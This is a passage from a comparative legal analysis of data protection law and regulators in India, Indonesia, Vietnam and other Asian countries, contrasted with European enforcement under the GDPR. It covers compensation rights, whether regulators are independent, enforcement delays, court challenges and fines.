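Asha might try a court instead, but section 39 bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Act empowers the Board to decide. The lender would argue that this covers the leak. Asha would answer that the Board can punish the lender but has no power to compensate her, so her claim is a different matter. She could add that, under section 38, the Act supplements other laws. Economic Laws Practice considers the question open, and until a court settles it, anyone who sues risks paying lawyers for a case that the court cannot hear.

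Even if the bar does not apply, the other ways to get compensation are limited. Asha could sue for negligence and use the lender's breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness, but Indian courts have hardly tested that argument in privacy cases. Consumer law protects people who pay for a service, so Asha probably qualifies because she pays interest, but the user of a free app might not. Constitutional courts sometimes award compensation when a public authority violates a fundamental right, which helps victims of government leaks more than it helps Asha.

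### The case for a lighter law

In a short official statement of reasons attached to the bill, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented data protection as a condition for the growth of the digital economy, and paired people's right to protect their data with the need to process it for lawful purposes. He promised a digital system that allows "easy and faster implementation", and favoured mediation and voluntary undertakings to settle cases quickly. The Act also lets the government exempt startups from some duties, including telling people what data they collect.

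India has more than a billion potential complainants, so speed matters. Economic Laws Practice accepts that making people complain to the company first may resolve routine grievances and leave fewer for the Board. Defenders of the Act can add that courts with a backlog of tens of millions of cases would have been slow to pay anyone, and that fines in the billions of rupees deter companies more than scattered claims for small losses. The penalties are much higher than those under the Information Technology Act.

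These are good arguments for keeping disputes out of court, but they do not require abolishing compensation. The Srikrishna draft had already avoided the courts by letting specialist adjudicators award it. Fines deter companies only if the Board imposes them. Companies were also liable under Section 43A before the Act, so repealing that section removes an existing liability.

The Act's defenders have a fair point that the GDPR also makes exceptions for the state. It does not govern national security, and it lets member states limit people's rights in order to fight crime. But such limits need a legislative measure and must be necessary and proportionate. India's 2018 draft set similar conditions, which the Act dropped while keeping the exemption.

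The Board has no record yet, so critics who question its independence base their case on its design. The Act does give members some protection, since the government cannot cut their pay after appointment and an outside tribunal hears appeals. Economic Laws Practice argues that observers should judge the Board by its practice as well as the statute. A case against a government department would be the best early test of its independence.

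### The position at the end of 2026

The Act is coming into force in three stages, set out in Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025). The definitions, the government's rule-making powers and the sections that create the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. The provisions on consent managers, which are registered companies through which people can give, review and withdraw their consent, followed a year later. Almost everything else takes effect on 13 May 2027, including companies' duties, people's rights, the Board's power to hear complaints and the penalties. The clause that requires the Board to act independently also takes effect only then, although the sections on appointments already apply.

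The Act amended the Right to Information Act, under which citizens can demand official documents, by removing the public-interest test from the exemption for personal information. Officials can still release such information under a separate, general clause if the public interest outweighs the harm, but the government now has a wider ground for refusing requests. The amendment took effect in November 2025, eighteen months before citizens can enforce their new rights over their data.

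The Board still has no members. It exists in law and has a head office in the Delhi region. A notification sets its membership at four plus a chairperson, according to DPDP Wiki, a reference site run by a compliance company. Early in the process, Storyboard18 reported that the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said the government was working out how to choose the members and wanted a smooth start. By then the digital system for the Board's online proceedings was in place. The ministry invited applications on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates 30 days. On 14 November the appointments were still not final, according to an unnamed ministry official in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

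For most of the Act, the delay has not yet made a difference, because the Board could not decide a complaint before May 2027 even if all its members had been appointed. Consent managers are the exception, because the Board must register them and the government announced on 14 November that eligible companies could now apply (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). Later that month, Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked whether the Board was ready. The delay also affects people who are already in court. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, found a growing number of judgments that refer litigants to the Board. Until May 2027, those litigants may do better under Section 43A, which remains in force.

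The Board has no members and no power to hear complaints, so it has decided no cases. The first rulings on the Act will probably come from the Supreme Court, where several challenges are pending. In *Venkatesh Nayak v. Union of India*, the petitioner argues that the executive's dominance over appointments compromises the Board's ability to judge fairly, especially when the government itself holds the data. If the court agrees, it could restore some of the independence that the drafters removed.

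A second petition comes from an association of 21 news publishers, including companies owned by the Ambani and Adani groups, two of India's largest conglomerates. *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* (Roy and Chatterjee, 2026) reports the publishers' complaint that journalists might need consent from the people they investigate, because the Act, unlike the 2018 draft, has no exemption for journalism. The publishers also challenge section 36, which lets the government demand information from companies and from the Board without a judge's approval. The official text lists that section under two starting dates, November 2025 and May 2027. According to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026), on 27 October 2026 the court asked the government to respond but refused to suspend the law before hearing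 its side. The court scheduled the petition to be heard with the other pending challenges on 17 November.

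## Indonesia's privacy law without a regulator

India postponed most of the duties in its Act until eighteen months after the Board was legally established. Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law, Law 27 of 2022, took effect on 17 October 2022 and gave companies and public bodies two years to comply, but set no date for creating a regulator. The grace period ended on 17 October 2024. More than two years later, the country still appears to have no data protection authority.

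### What the law took from the GDPR

*Cross-Border Personal Data Transfers* (Penasthika, 2026) traces much of the law to the GDPR. The borrowed parts include the definitions, the lawful grounds for using data, companies' duties, and the relationship between controllers, who decide why and how to use data, and processors, who handle it for them.

The law goes further than the GDPR in some places. It can apply to the data of Indonesian citizens abroad, whereas the GDPR's reach does not depend on nationality. Article 46 keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting a leak, but requires the company to tell the people affected whatever the risk. Article 12 gives people a right to sue for compensation, a right India removed from its law. The law's duties also apply to ministries, with exceptions for purposes such as national security and law enforcement.

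Indonesia's fines are lighter than the GDPR's. Untari (2026), in *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan*, puts the maximum at 2% of a company's annual revenue. That is the lower of the GDPR's two percentages, and Indonesia has no fixed-sum alternative for companies that hold a lot of data but earn little. Even so, a company with revenue of 10 trillion rupiah could face a fine of 200 billion rupiah.

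### An authority with no start date

The articles on the authority are much less detailed than their European equivalents. Indonesia's Constitutional Court reproduced most of them in Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 153/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026), a ruling on one of the petitions described below. Article 58 assigns data protection to an "institution" that the president designates and that answers to the president, and leaves everything else about it to a presidential regulation. Article 59 gives the institution its functions, including supervision and help with settling disputes out of court. Article 60 lists fifteen powers, including powers to fine companies, summon public bodies, inspect computer systems and assess transfers of data abroad. Article 61 leaves the procedures for using them to a separate government regulation. The four articles don't give the institution's head a term of office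 or protection against dismissal, and they don't set a budget or a deadline.

Article 58 was a compromise. Many legislators wanted an independent body, while the communications ministry wanted to run the authority itself. The dispute stalled the bill in 2021, and the two sides settled it by leaving the decision to the president.

The GDPR also gave companies two years to prepare, but it offered no model for setting up a regulator from nothing, because EU countries already had data protection authorities under a 1995 directive. When the GDPR began to apply in 2018, those authorities had offices, staff and years of past decisions. Indonesia copied the two-year wait without the institutions that had made it long enough in the EU. Watson's theory predicts this kind of loss, since a drafter who reads only the GDPR would not learn how long its regulators took to build.

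A deadline for setting up the authority would have given parliament and the courts a date after which the president was in breach, though the president might have missed it anyway. Without one, the government could still describe its work as in progress in October 2024, when any company that was unprepared was breaking the law.

### Which rules work in the meantime

Suppose an online shop in Bandung leaks its customers' addresses and identity numbers. It must notify the customers and the authority in writing, but the authority does not exist yet. If the shop tells nobody, Article 57 provides for a warning, a suspension of its data processing, deletion of the data or a fine. Only the authority can impose these sanctions, so for now they cannot be enforced.

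The communications ministry does some of the missing authority's work. Older regulations on electronic systems, which remain valid where they do not conflict with the new law, let the ministry warn companies or block access to their services. The ministry has also supervised data protection in the authority's absence, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). But it cannot impose the new law's 2% fine.

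By the start of September 2026 the government had issued the law's long-awaited implementing rules, Government Regulation 33 of 2026. Juwita (2026) reported in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* that the regulation gave businesses the clarity they had sought, but that enforcement still depended on the president approving the authority.

The rules on sending data abroad partly work without a regulator. Under Article 56, a company may send data to a country whose protection is at least equal to Indonesia's. If the country falls short, the company needs adequate and binding safeguards, such as contract terms, and if it has none, it needs the consent of the people concerned. Companies can write contracts and ask for consent without a regulator, but judging a foreign country's law is harder. In January 2026 the Constitutional Court held that the exporting company must check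 the destination itself, but that the system also needs an active authority to evaluate transfers. Until there is one, no authority can confirm or correct a company's judgement that a country is safe.

The criminal provisions need only police, prosecutors and judges, which Indonesia already had. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026), a briefing by a Jakarta law firm, reports at least 23 criminal cases involving the law by March 2026, along with seven civil cases and six Constitutional Court decisions. It describes three criminal judgments from 2025. The first concerned using other people's identity details to open Telegram accounts and make money from one-time passwords. The second concerned breaking into government systems and selling employees' data on the dark web. The third concerned misusing personal data to reactivate a dormant account.

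These convictions show that judges will apply the law, but they make it look more effective than it is. In the second and third cases, the courts relied mainly on an older statute on electronic transactions and used the new law only as an alternative basis, so they could probably have convicted without it. All three cases were about people who misused data. None of the courts had to decide whether an organisation had protected its data properly, which is the subject of most of the provisions borrowed from the GDPR.

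People can also sue. In January 2026 three former contract workers brought a claim in the West Jakarta District Court, partly because the company had allegedly checked their credit histories without consent. The court had not ruled by March. Claimants have to gather their own evidence, whereas an authority could demand documents, inspect the company's systems and publish findings that claimants could use.

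The duty to appoint a data protection officer, an employee or adviser who monitors compliance, also applies without a regulator. The law listed three conditions joined by "and", which suggested that only organisations meeting all three had to appoint an officer. In 2025 the Constitutional Court widened the duty by ruling that any one condition was enough. Companies can follow the wider rule immediately, but they face no fine for ignoring it.

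### The petitions over the missing authority

The court has been less receptive to other challenges, rejecting all three petitions filed against the law in 2025, according to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners. One was the case on transfers. In another, the petitioner wanted consent to count only if given with a certified electronic signature. The judges replied that such details belonged in implementing regulations, which the government had not yet issued. In the third, a civil society coalition sought protection for people who disclose personal data in the public interest. *Indonesian Constitutional Cases Challenge PDP Law* (Greenleaf and Rahman, 2026) explains that the court saw no need for a new exception, because judges must interpret "unlawful" disclosure alongside other laws that already protect such interests.

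In April 2026 a legal consultant, two advocates and a student directly challenged the absence of the authority in court. They asked the court to set the government a two-year deadline for creating it and issuing the regulation on its procedures. The advocates argued that they had no clear forum for bringing a client's complaint and no official findings to help them prove a case.

On 17 June the court ruled the petition inadmissible without considering these arguments. One of the petitioners' requests challenged both Article 58(5) and Article 61 but proposed new wording only for Article 58(5), and the next request challenged Article 61 again. The judges found the requests inconsistent and the petition therefore unclear. At a hearing in May, they had advised the petitioners to clarify their requests. The court did not decide whether the constitution requires the president to act within any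 particular time.

A week later the court held a preliminary hearing on another petition, from five bank customers and users of digital services. Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Urgensi Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi Diuji ke MK* (2026) reports that one of them claimed an actual loss from the misuse of a relative's account data, and that the group asked the court to rule that the authority must exist in practice. They argued that it should be independent so that it could act against public bodies as well as companies.

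Five other petitioners withdrew a challenge to the law in June. One of their reasons, recorded in Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Ketetapan Nomor 237/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026), was that existing administrative procedures could still remedy their losses. This appears to conflict with the claim that victims have nowhere to go. They can both be true if the ministry can receive a complaint and press a company to respond, but cannot impose the new law's sanctions.

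### The trade agreement with the United States

On 19 February 2026 Indonesia signed a trade agreement in which it promised to provide certainty for transfers of personal data to the United States by recognising US data protection as adequate under Indonesian law. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners read this as implying automatic recognition. Greenleaf and Rahman report that Indonesian officials deny that recognition is automatic and insist that Indonesia promised only to apply its own law.

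Signing the agreement did not change the law on transfers. According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, the agreement must first be ratified, a process that begins with its submission to the House of Representatives. The firm also expects adequacy to require a formal assessment by the authority, which a trade agreement cannot replace. A month before the signing, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament need not approve transfers, but it left unclear whether those to the United States would rest on an adequacy finding, binding safeguards or individual consent.

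Unlike the prospect of an EU adequacy decision, the American agreement gives Indonesia no reason to make its regulator independent. It commits Indonesia to a particular conclusion about American law, and the quality of Indonesia's own regulator has no bearing on that. The agreement may still hasten the authority's creation, because the government could need a body to issue the finding. But the head of the new authority, who would owe the job to the president, would have to assess the United States after the government had already promised the answer.

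### The planned body

The draft presidential regulation became public at the end of February 2026. According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, it would create an agency outside the ministries. The agency would have a head, appointed by the president, and three deputies, responsible for policy, disputes and enforcement. It would report to the president through the communications ministry, which would have no say over its operations. At first it would borrow staff and resources from the ministry's data protection unit, whose staff would later transfer to the agency.

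In July the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said that the agency would "operate independently across all its structures", according to Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026). It may do so in its daily work, but it would not be an independent regulator in the strict sense, because the president would choose its head and the statute makes it answerable to him. The draft could add a fixed term or protection against dismissal, but a later president could remove either without parliament by amending the regulation. India's parliament at least wrote a guarantee of independence into the Act.

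Its progress has been slow. Harian Jogja reports the timeline a senior official gave parliament in February 2026. Officials worked on the draft from late 2022 until 2024. The president authorized the formal process on 4 March 2025, more than four months after the law took full effect. A committee of ministries discussed the text until September 2025, and the law ministry began checking it against other legislation that October.

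By 11 March 2026, according to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, the draft was with the State Secretariat, awaiting the president's approval. In July, Patria said that drafting was in its final stages and that the target was about two months away. On 4 November, another official said that the draft was final and had gone to the president through the State Secretariat, which is roughly where the law firm had said it was eight months earlier. It may have gone back for changes in between. No signature seems to have been reported by early December. The ministry has prepared a task force to keep supervision running during the handover.

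### Why it has taken so long

*Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi dan Implikasinya terhadap Efektivitas UU PDP* (2026), an Indonesian law article, attributes the authority's absence to the lack of a government regulation on its structure, working methods and funding. But the statute leaves the authority's organisation to a presidential regulation and requires a government regulation only for its procedures. The government has since issued Regulation 33, and the authority still does not exist.

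Cost is a partly convincing explanation for the delay. In January 2025 President Prabowo Subianto ordered spending cuts of about 306 trillion rupiah, which made it a bad time to propose a new agency. Yet a few months earlier he had expanded the cabinet from 34 ministers to 48. The planned authority would also start with people and resources the ministry already has, so its first year need not be expensive. A lack of money may limit how many inspectors the authority eventually employs, but it does not easily explain why the authority has had no head for four years.

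Rivalry between ministries fits the record better. The communications ministry fought for control of the authority while the bill was in parliament. The current draft keeps the ministry as the authority's channel to the president but denies it operational control, which looks like a negotiated settlement. The evidence is circumstantial, because the official timetable shows which ministries handled the draft but not what they disagreed about. Some of the delay may be ordinary procedure, since a new agency in Indonesia has to go through several ministries in turn.

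The government also has reason to avoid supervision. Of the ten reported leaks that the April petitioners submitted as evidence, at least seven involved public bodies or state-linked companies, including the national health insurer, the election commission and the electricity company. Most of those reports predate the law. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on a temporary national data centre disrupted more than 200 public bodies. A vigorous authority would have had to investigate the communications ministry, which was responsible for the centre and also drafted the authority's rules.

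Kahn-Freund's theory and isomorphic mimicry both predict a statute without a working regulator. But fear of supervision explains the planned authority's weak independence better than it explains the long delay in creating it, because an authority whose head depends on the president poses little threat to him. The delay more likely comes from ministries bargaining over who controls the authority, with no deadline for reaching agreement.

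## Vietnam and other Asian countries with regulators inside government

Unlike Indonesia, which passed a privacy law before it had anyone to enforce it, Vietnam gave enforcement to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and already had staff, money and power over companies. A shortage of capacity therefore explains little of why Vietnam's rules differ from the GDPR. China, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines also keep their data regulators inside or close to government, but some are far more active than others.

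### From a decree to a law

Vietnam's first general rules on personal data came in Decree 13, which the government issued in April 2023 and which took effect that July. Shivhare, Lee and Paulger (2025), in *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime*, explain that a decree needs no vote in the National Assembly and gives way to any conflicting law. Decree 13 also set no maximum fines. The Hanoi Times' *New governmental decree enhances personal data protection* mentioned only that violators could face disciplinary, administrative or criminal penalties, and Kaohoon International's *Vietnam* later described "visible delays" in enforcement.

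The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) replaced the decree on 1 January 2026. Much of it resembles European law. People can see, correct and delete their data, object to its use, complain, sue and claim compensation. Companies must assess the impact of their processing and report serious violations within 72 hours. The maximum fine for sending data abroad illegally is 5% of the previous year's revenue, compared with 4% under the GDPR.

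On paper, the Vietnamese law is stricter than the GDPR for companies but looser for the government. Companies depend more on consent than they do in Europe, where the GDPR also lets them rely on their legitimate interests, such as preventing fraud, if these outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Shivhare and colleagues found no equivalent ground in the Vietnamese law. State agencies need no consent for work that other laws assign to them, and Article 11 lets Communist Party and state bodies combine personal data from several sources for "leadership" and state management.

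The detailed fines came last, in the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026). It took effect on 19 August 2026, more than three years after Decree 13. For most violations, the maximum fine is 3 billion dong, or about $113,000, regardless of the company's size. The fine for trading in personal data can reach ten times the proceeds.

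Decree 330 also narrows the 5% fine. The percentage applies only to revenue earned in Vietnam, and only if the company exposed the data of at least 10,000 citizens or harmed national security by continuing a transfer after an order to stop. If a company with Vietnamese revenue of 1 trillion dong sent data abroad without an impact assessment and the data of 500,000 people leaked, it would be fined 20 to 30 billion dong. If nothing leaked, it would be fined 30 to 50 million dong, less than $2,000, for the missing assessment.

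### The police as data regulator

The ministry's Department of Cybersecurity and High-Tech Crime Prevention does most of the regulatory work. It reviews impact assessments, inspects companies and receives reports of violations. The minister proposed the decrees that set the detailed rules and fines. Because it belongs to a ministry, the department does not meet any part of the definition of an independent regulator.

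Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security has a conflict of interest as the data protection regulator, because it also runs the national population database and is one of the country's largest users of personal data. Someone who suspected the police of misusing a file would have to complain to the police. EU countries have separate rules for police data, but an independent authority must supervise how the police apply them.

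Vietnam's general rule on data leaks also omits the GDPR's duty to tell affected people about high-risk leaks. It requires a report only to the ministry's agency. Narrower provisions, such as those on financial data and on harm from biometric data, require informing the people affected. A shop that leaked its customers' home addresses could comply with the general rule without telling them.

Shivhare and colleagues describe data protection enforcement in Vietnam as closely tied to national security, public order and cybersecurity. Decree 330's 82 articles cover cybersecurity as well as personal data, according to *Mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. They include penalties for spreading false or unverified information, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' briefing *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection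 Sanctions Decree* (2026). A social media company that reports a leak is therefore reporting to the ministry that also polices what its users post. A new data security law, described in November 2026 in VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026), strengthens the connection by prohibiting the use of data and AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order.

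The smaller fines suggest the government's priorities. A company that refuses to let customers see the data it holds on them faces a fine of 20 to 30 million dong, at most about $1,130. The fine is the same for failing to send the ministry an impact assessment, but up to 100 million dong for putting misleading information in one. Fines are larger for serious harm to individuals. For example, using technology to collect data illegally from thousands of people can result in a fine of 800 million dong.

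A police regulator also has the advantage of investigators and technical staff, and it can pursue the criminals who steal and sell data as well as the companies that fail to protect it. World Law Group's *Privacy & Data Protection Group Highlights Key Regulatory Developments Across Asia* (2026) noted in May that nobody had reported an enforcement action under the 2025 law. That is weak evidence of inactivity, since the government had not yet issued the schedule of fines. Tilleke & Gibbins expected active enforcement to follow. Meanwhile, the Vietnam Competition Commission had been using consumer law, including rules on consent to the use of personal data, against major companies.

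Leaks from public institutions would show whether the ministry is willing to act against the state. In September 2025 the central bank's National Credit Information Center reported suspected unauthorised access to its database. A hacker group claimed responsibility and, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, allegedly offered more than 160 million records for sale.

### What happens to an impact assessment

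The GDPR's impact assessment is mainly a way of making a company think before it acts. The company has to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how to prevent it. The company normally keeps the assessment, and Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before processing only if a high risk would remain despite its precautions.

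Vietnam's version works differently. Small companies can opt out of impact assessments until 2031 unless they directly process sensitive data, which includes health data. A small chain of clinics in Da Nang that starts using a booking system that stores patients' records on a server in Singapore would therefore have to prepare two files, one on its processing and one on the transfer abroad, and send the originals to the ministry within 60 days of starting.

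The Government of Vietnam's *Decree Elaborating on Certain Articles and Implementation Measures* (2025), known as Decree 356, lists what the files must contain. The clinics must supply diagrams of their systems and data flows, along with copies of contracts and internal policies. The transfer file must also describe the system in Singapore and assess how well the recipient protects data. Both files must cover risks and possible harm, but the list omits the GDPR's requirement to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

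The ministry has 15 days to decide whether each file meets the requirements. If one falls short, the clinics have 30 days to complete it. They must then update the files every six months if certain details change, and within ten days of some changes, such as a reorganisation. Inspectors can check the assessments during routine or ad hoc visits, according to Mondaq's *Key developments in personal data protection under Decree 356*. If the clinics never prepared the processing file, the ministry could order them to stop processing personal data until they had filed one and received confirmation. Clinics cannot treat patients without records, so this power would make the assessment work much like a licence.

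State agencies do not have to file either assessment, so the ministry receives technical descriptions of where private companies keep personal data, while the public gets no comparable account of government databases. The files could still protect people, because companies must map their own systems to write them, and investigators could use the maps after a leak. European regulators rarely see companies' assessments, so they may not know when one is careless. But a company has less reason to discuss its weaknesses frankly in an assessment written for the police, especially as the same department can fine it.

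The rules on sending data abroad show the change in purpose most clearly. *Global norms and regional innovation* (Le, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) describes how the EU's Court of Justice struck down a data agreement with the United States in 2020 because American surveillance laws gave the US government too much access to Europeans' data. The court was protecting individuals from a foreign state. In Vietnam, the law's specific power to suspend transfers covers those that threaten national defence or security. Decree 330 adds suspension as a penalty for some large leaks, but a person's exposure to foreign surveillance is not by itself a ground for suspension.

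The tool's name comes from Europe, but its procedure has a closer model in China, which introduced security reviews of data transfers in 2022. Hogan Lovells' *Asia-Pacific Data, Privacy and Cybersecurity Guide 2025* (2025) finds the influence of these reviews in the procedure that Vietnam launched in 2023. Few Chinese applications succeeded, and China relaxed its rules in 2024. Legrand's theory that a copied rule changes meaning in a new legal system seems to fit the Vietnamese assessment well. However, the drafters also changed the wording, adding filing deadlines, official approval and an exemption for the state, so much of the shift in meaning is visible in the text.

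### Five other regulators

The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has tracked the spread of privacy laws for more than a decade. *Global Data Privacy Laws 2023* counted 162 countries with such laws, and the 2025 edition counted 172. Greenleaf's book *Asian Data Privacy Laws* (2014) covered 26 Asian jurisdictions, only 14 of which then had specialised privacy laws. These counts record only whether a law exists. To judge enforcement, Greenleaf drew on the theory of responsive regulation, which holds that a regulator needs sanctions ranging from mild to severe and must use them visibly enough for companies to expect them.

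*Regulatory Strategies of Data Protection Authorities in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Paulger, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) compares how active ten regulators were, without ranking their effectiveness. The table combines its findings on five of these regulators with the main provisions of each country's law and some prominent cases.

| Country | Who appoints the regulator | Is the state covered? | Largest penalty | Can individuals claim compensation? | Enforcement record |
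|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Communist Party and government leaders | Yes, but state bodies face correction orders and staff discipline instead of fines | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | Yes, and the company must disprove fault | Highly active by 2024; fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan in 2022 |
| Malaysia | A minister | No | 1 million ringgit, three years in prison, or both | Not under the privacy law | Less active; no annual report from 2022 to September 2024 |
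| Singapore | A minister appoints the board of the agency that acts as regulator | No, separate rules apply | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher | Yes, in court | Moderately to highly active; publishes its decisions |
| Thailand | The cabinet, from a selection committee's choices | Yes, with exceptions for security bodies, parliament and courts | 5 million baht per administrative offence | Yes, plus punitive damages of up to twice the loss | Began moving from rulemaking to enforcement by 2024 |
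| Philippines | The president | Yes, with exceptions for some official functions | 5 million pesos, and prison for some offences | Yes, and the regulator can award it | Highly active by 2024 |

Regulators close to government can punish companies. In July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion, more than any European authority had then imposed under the GDPR. But the investigation began two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and the regulator cited national security as well as violations of users' privacy. The size of the fine is therefore poor evidence of how well China protects individuals in ordinary cases.

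Singapore's enforcement record is steadier. Since 2016, its regulator has been part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that also promotes the digital industry. In 2019 it fined two organisations in the public hospital system a total of S$1 million after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients. In 2025 it fined the casino resort Marina Bay Sands S$315,000 over a leak that affected about 665,000 customers. These fines are small compared with the maximum, but other companies can learn from the published decisions which precautions the regulator expects.

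Fines on companies don't show whether a regulator can restrain the state. A case from the Philippines is better evidence. After hackers leaked the records of some 55 million voters in 2016, the country's privacy commission recommended the criminal prosecution of the election commission's chairman. This was bold for a new regulator, though the election commission is separate from the president, who appoints the privacy commissioners. Thailand's regulator fined an online retailer 7 million baht in 2024 for several offences together. A year later it fined a state agency about 153,000 baht, or less than $5,000. CEPA, a Washington research group, describes the Thai regulator as independent in its map of the GDPR's spread, but the digital ministry's top official is the regulator's vice-chair, so it does not meet the strict definition of independence.

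### Losses and deliberate choices

Three of the five laws are older than the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, so their original texts could not have lost anything in copying it. Malaysia passed its law in 2010, and Singapore and the Philippines passed theirs in 2012. The Philippine law drew on the EU's 1995 directive. Singapore's drafters studied laws from Canada, New Zealand, Hong Kong, Australia and Europe, and the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines.

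Singapore chose to exempt public agencies from its privacy law. A 2018 law on the public sector partly makes up for this by making it a crime for officials to misuse data. However, the privacy regulator cannot investigate the agencies, and people cannot sue them under the privacy law.

Malaysia is a clearer case of selective copying. In 2024 its parliament amended its data protection law to add several duties from the GDPR, including reporting leaks and appointing data protection officers. It also raised the maximum fine but kept it as a fixed sum. It left the federal and state governments exempt and added no right to compensation. Legislators had the European text available and took the parts that bind companies, which supports Kahn-Freund's view that political power determines what gets left out.

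Thailand's 2019 data protection law follows the GDPR closely, but replaces fines based on turnover with a maximum of about $150,000 per offence. This weakens the deterrent, because a large company can easily pay that sum. The law also allows punitive damages, which make up for some of this loss if victims can afford to sue.

China took many individual rights and company duties from the GDPR but put them into a system designed for state security. Hogan Lovells describes China's privacy law as one of three, alongside laws on cybersecurity and on data important to the state. An independent regulator would have conflicted with that design, and nothing suggests that China's legislators left one out by mistake.

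Le and colleagues call the wider pattern in South-East Asia "selective translation". Consent rules and individual rights have spread widely, but countries still disagree about institutions and about storing data domestically. Watson's theory can explain why the rights spread, but the lack of guarantees that regulators will be independent suggests a political cause.

### How well the GDPR works in Europe

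Researchers often use the GDPR as their standard without asking how well it works. Sharma, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World*, reviewed 21 privacy studies and found that 14 considered only the GDPR. A fair comparison has to include how Europe applies its own rules.

European regulators have imposed €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, according to a January 2026 survey by the law firm DLA Piper. Ireland imposed more than half of that total because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. But Ireland cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and the largest companies usually appeal. It has collected less than 1% of the sums it has imposed.

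The Austrian campaign group noyb calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This figure understates enforcement, because authorities reject some complaints as unfounded and settle others by getting the company to comply. noyb also brings many complaints itself and has an interest in faster decisions. Still, regulators share some of its concerns. In 2024 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published interviews with 70 staff from authorities in all 27 member states, most of whom reported a shortage of people and money.

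Cross-border cases have been especially slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, though the Irish regulator disputed the group's method. The EU has since adopted a regulation that will set deadlines for such cases, generally 12 to 15 months, from April 2027.

Article 83(7) of the GDPR also lets each member state decide whether its public bodies can be fined, and Germany and Austria largely exempt theirs. China is therefore not alone in choosing not to fine state bodies. In Europe, however, an independent authority can still investigate a ministry and order it to stop processing data.

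European governments have also tried to keep regulators under their control. The European Commission took Germany, Austria and Hungary to the Court of Justice under the 1995 data protection directive and won all three cases, in 2010, 2012 and 2014 respectively. Hungary had ended its data protection commissioner's term early. Austria had placed its regulator's office inside the Federal Chancellery, an arrangement much like those in several Asian countries. Austria had to change its law after the judgment, but no outside court can order Vietnam or Malaysia to do so.

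## Japan and South Korea, where EU recognition strengthened the regulator

The EU cannot order Japan or South Korea to change their privacy regulators, but it can withhold an adequacy decision until a country has a regulator that satisfies it. Japan received one in January 2019 and South Korea in December 2021.

### South Korea's divided enforcement

South Korea passed its Personal Information Protection Act in 2011 and set up the Personal Information Protection Commission the same year. At first the commission mostly deliberated and gave advice. The interior ministry enforced the Act, the Korea Communications Commission policed telecom and internet companies under a separate statute, and the Financial Services Commission supervised banks' use of credit data.

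The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2021), which recognised South Korea's data protection as adequate, credits the interior ministry and the communications regulator with a strong record of fines and corrective measures against companies, universities and hospitals. But the interior ministry also ran government databases, including the register of residents, and its minister served under the president. The privacy commission was more independent of the government but could not punish anyone. The EU requires an independent authority with adequate enforcement powers, but in South Korea the independence and the powers belonged to different offices. Talks stalled twice over this, the second time after South Korea proposed a decision limited to companies under the communications regulator.

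An amendment that took effect in August 2020 gave the privacy commission the enforcement powers of the interior ministry and the communications regulator. The commission can now inspect premises, demand documents, order a company to stop processing data and impose fines. The president appoints all nine members, five of them on the National Assembly's recommendation. Parties other than the president's propose three of those five. Members can lose their posts only on grounds listed in the Act. The prime minister's general power to overturn the decisions of government agencies does not extend to the commission's investigations and enforcement. By 2021 the commission had 154 staff and a budget of about €35 million.

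South Korea's regulator still falls short of the strict definition of an independent regulator, because the president chooses the chair on the prime minister's recommendation and the finance ministry reviews the budget before the Assembly votes on it. Members serve three years, one year less than the GDPR minimum. The European Commission accepted these arrangements and said, in a press release carried by WiredGov, that the reform confirmed the importance of an independent authority with effective powers.

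### Fines since 2020

The Korean regulator used its new powers at once. Its 2021 annual report, as the European Commission summarises it, recorded measures against about 34 public authorities and 140 companies. The Act capped ordinary fines at 50 million won, less than €40,000, but online services also faced a surcharge based on their revenue. One company had to pay 6.7 billion won in December 2020 for failures of security, consent and transparency.

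In September 2022 South Korea's regulator fined Google 69.2 billion won and Meta 30.8 billion won for tracking people's activity on other websites without valid consent. A Seoul court upheld both fines in January 2025. A 2023 amendment extended such fines to organisations of every kind and capped them at 3% of total revenue, excluding revenue unrelated to the violation.

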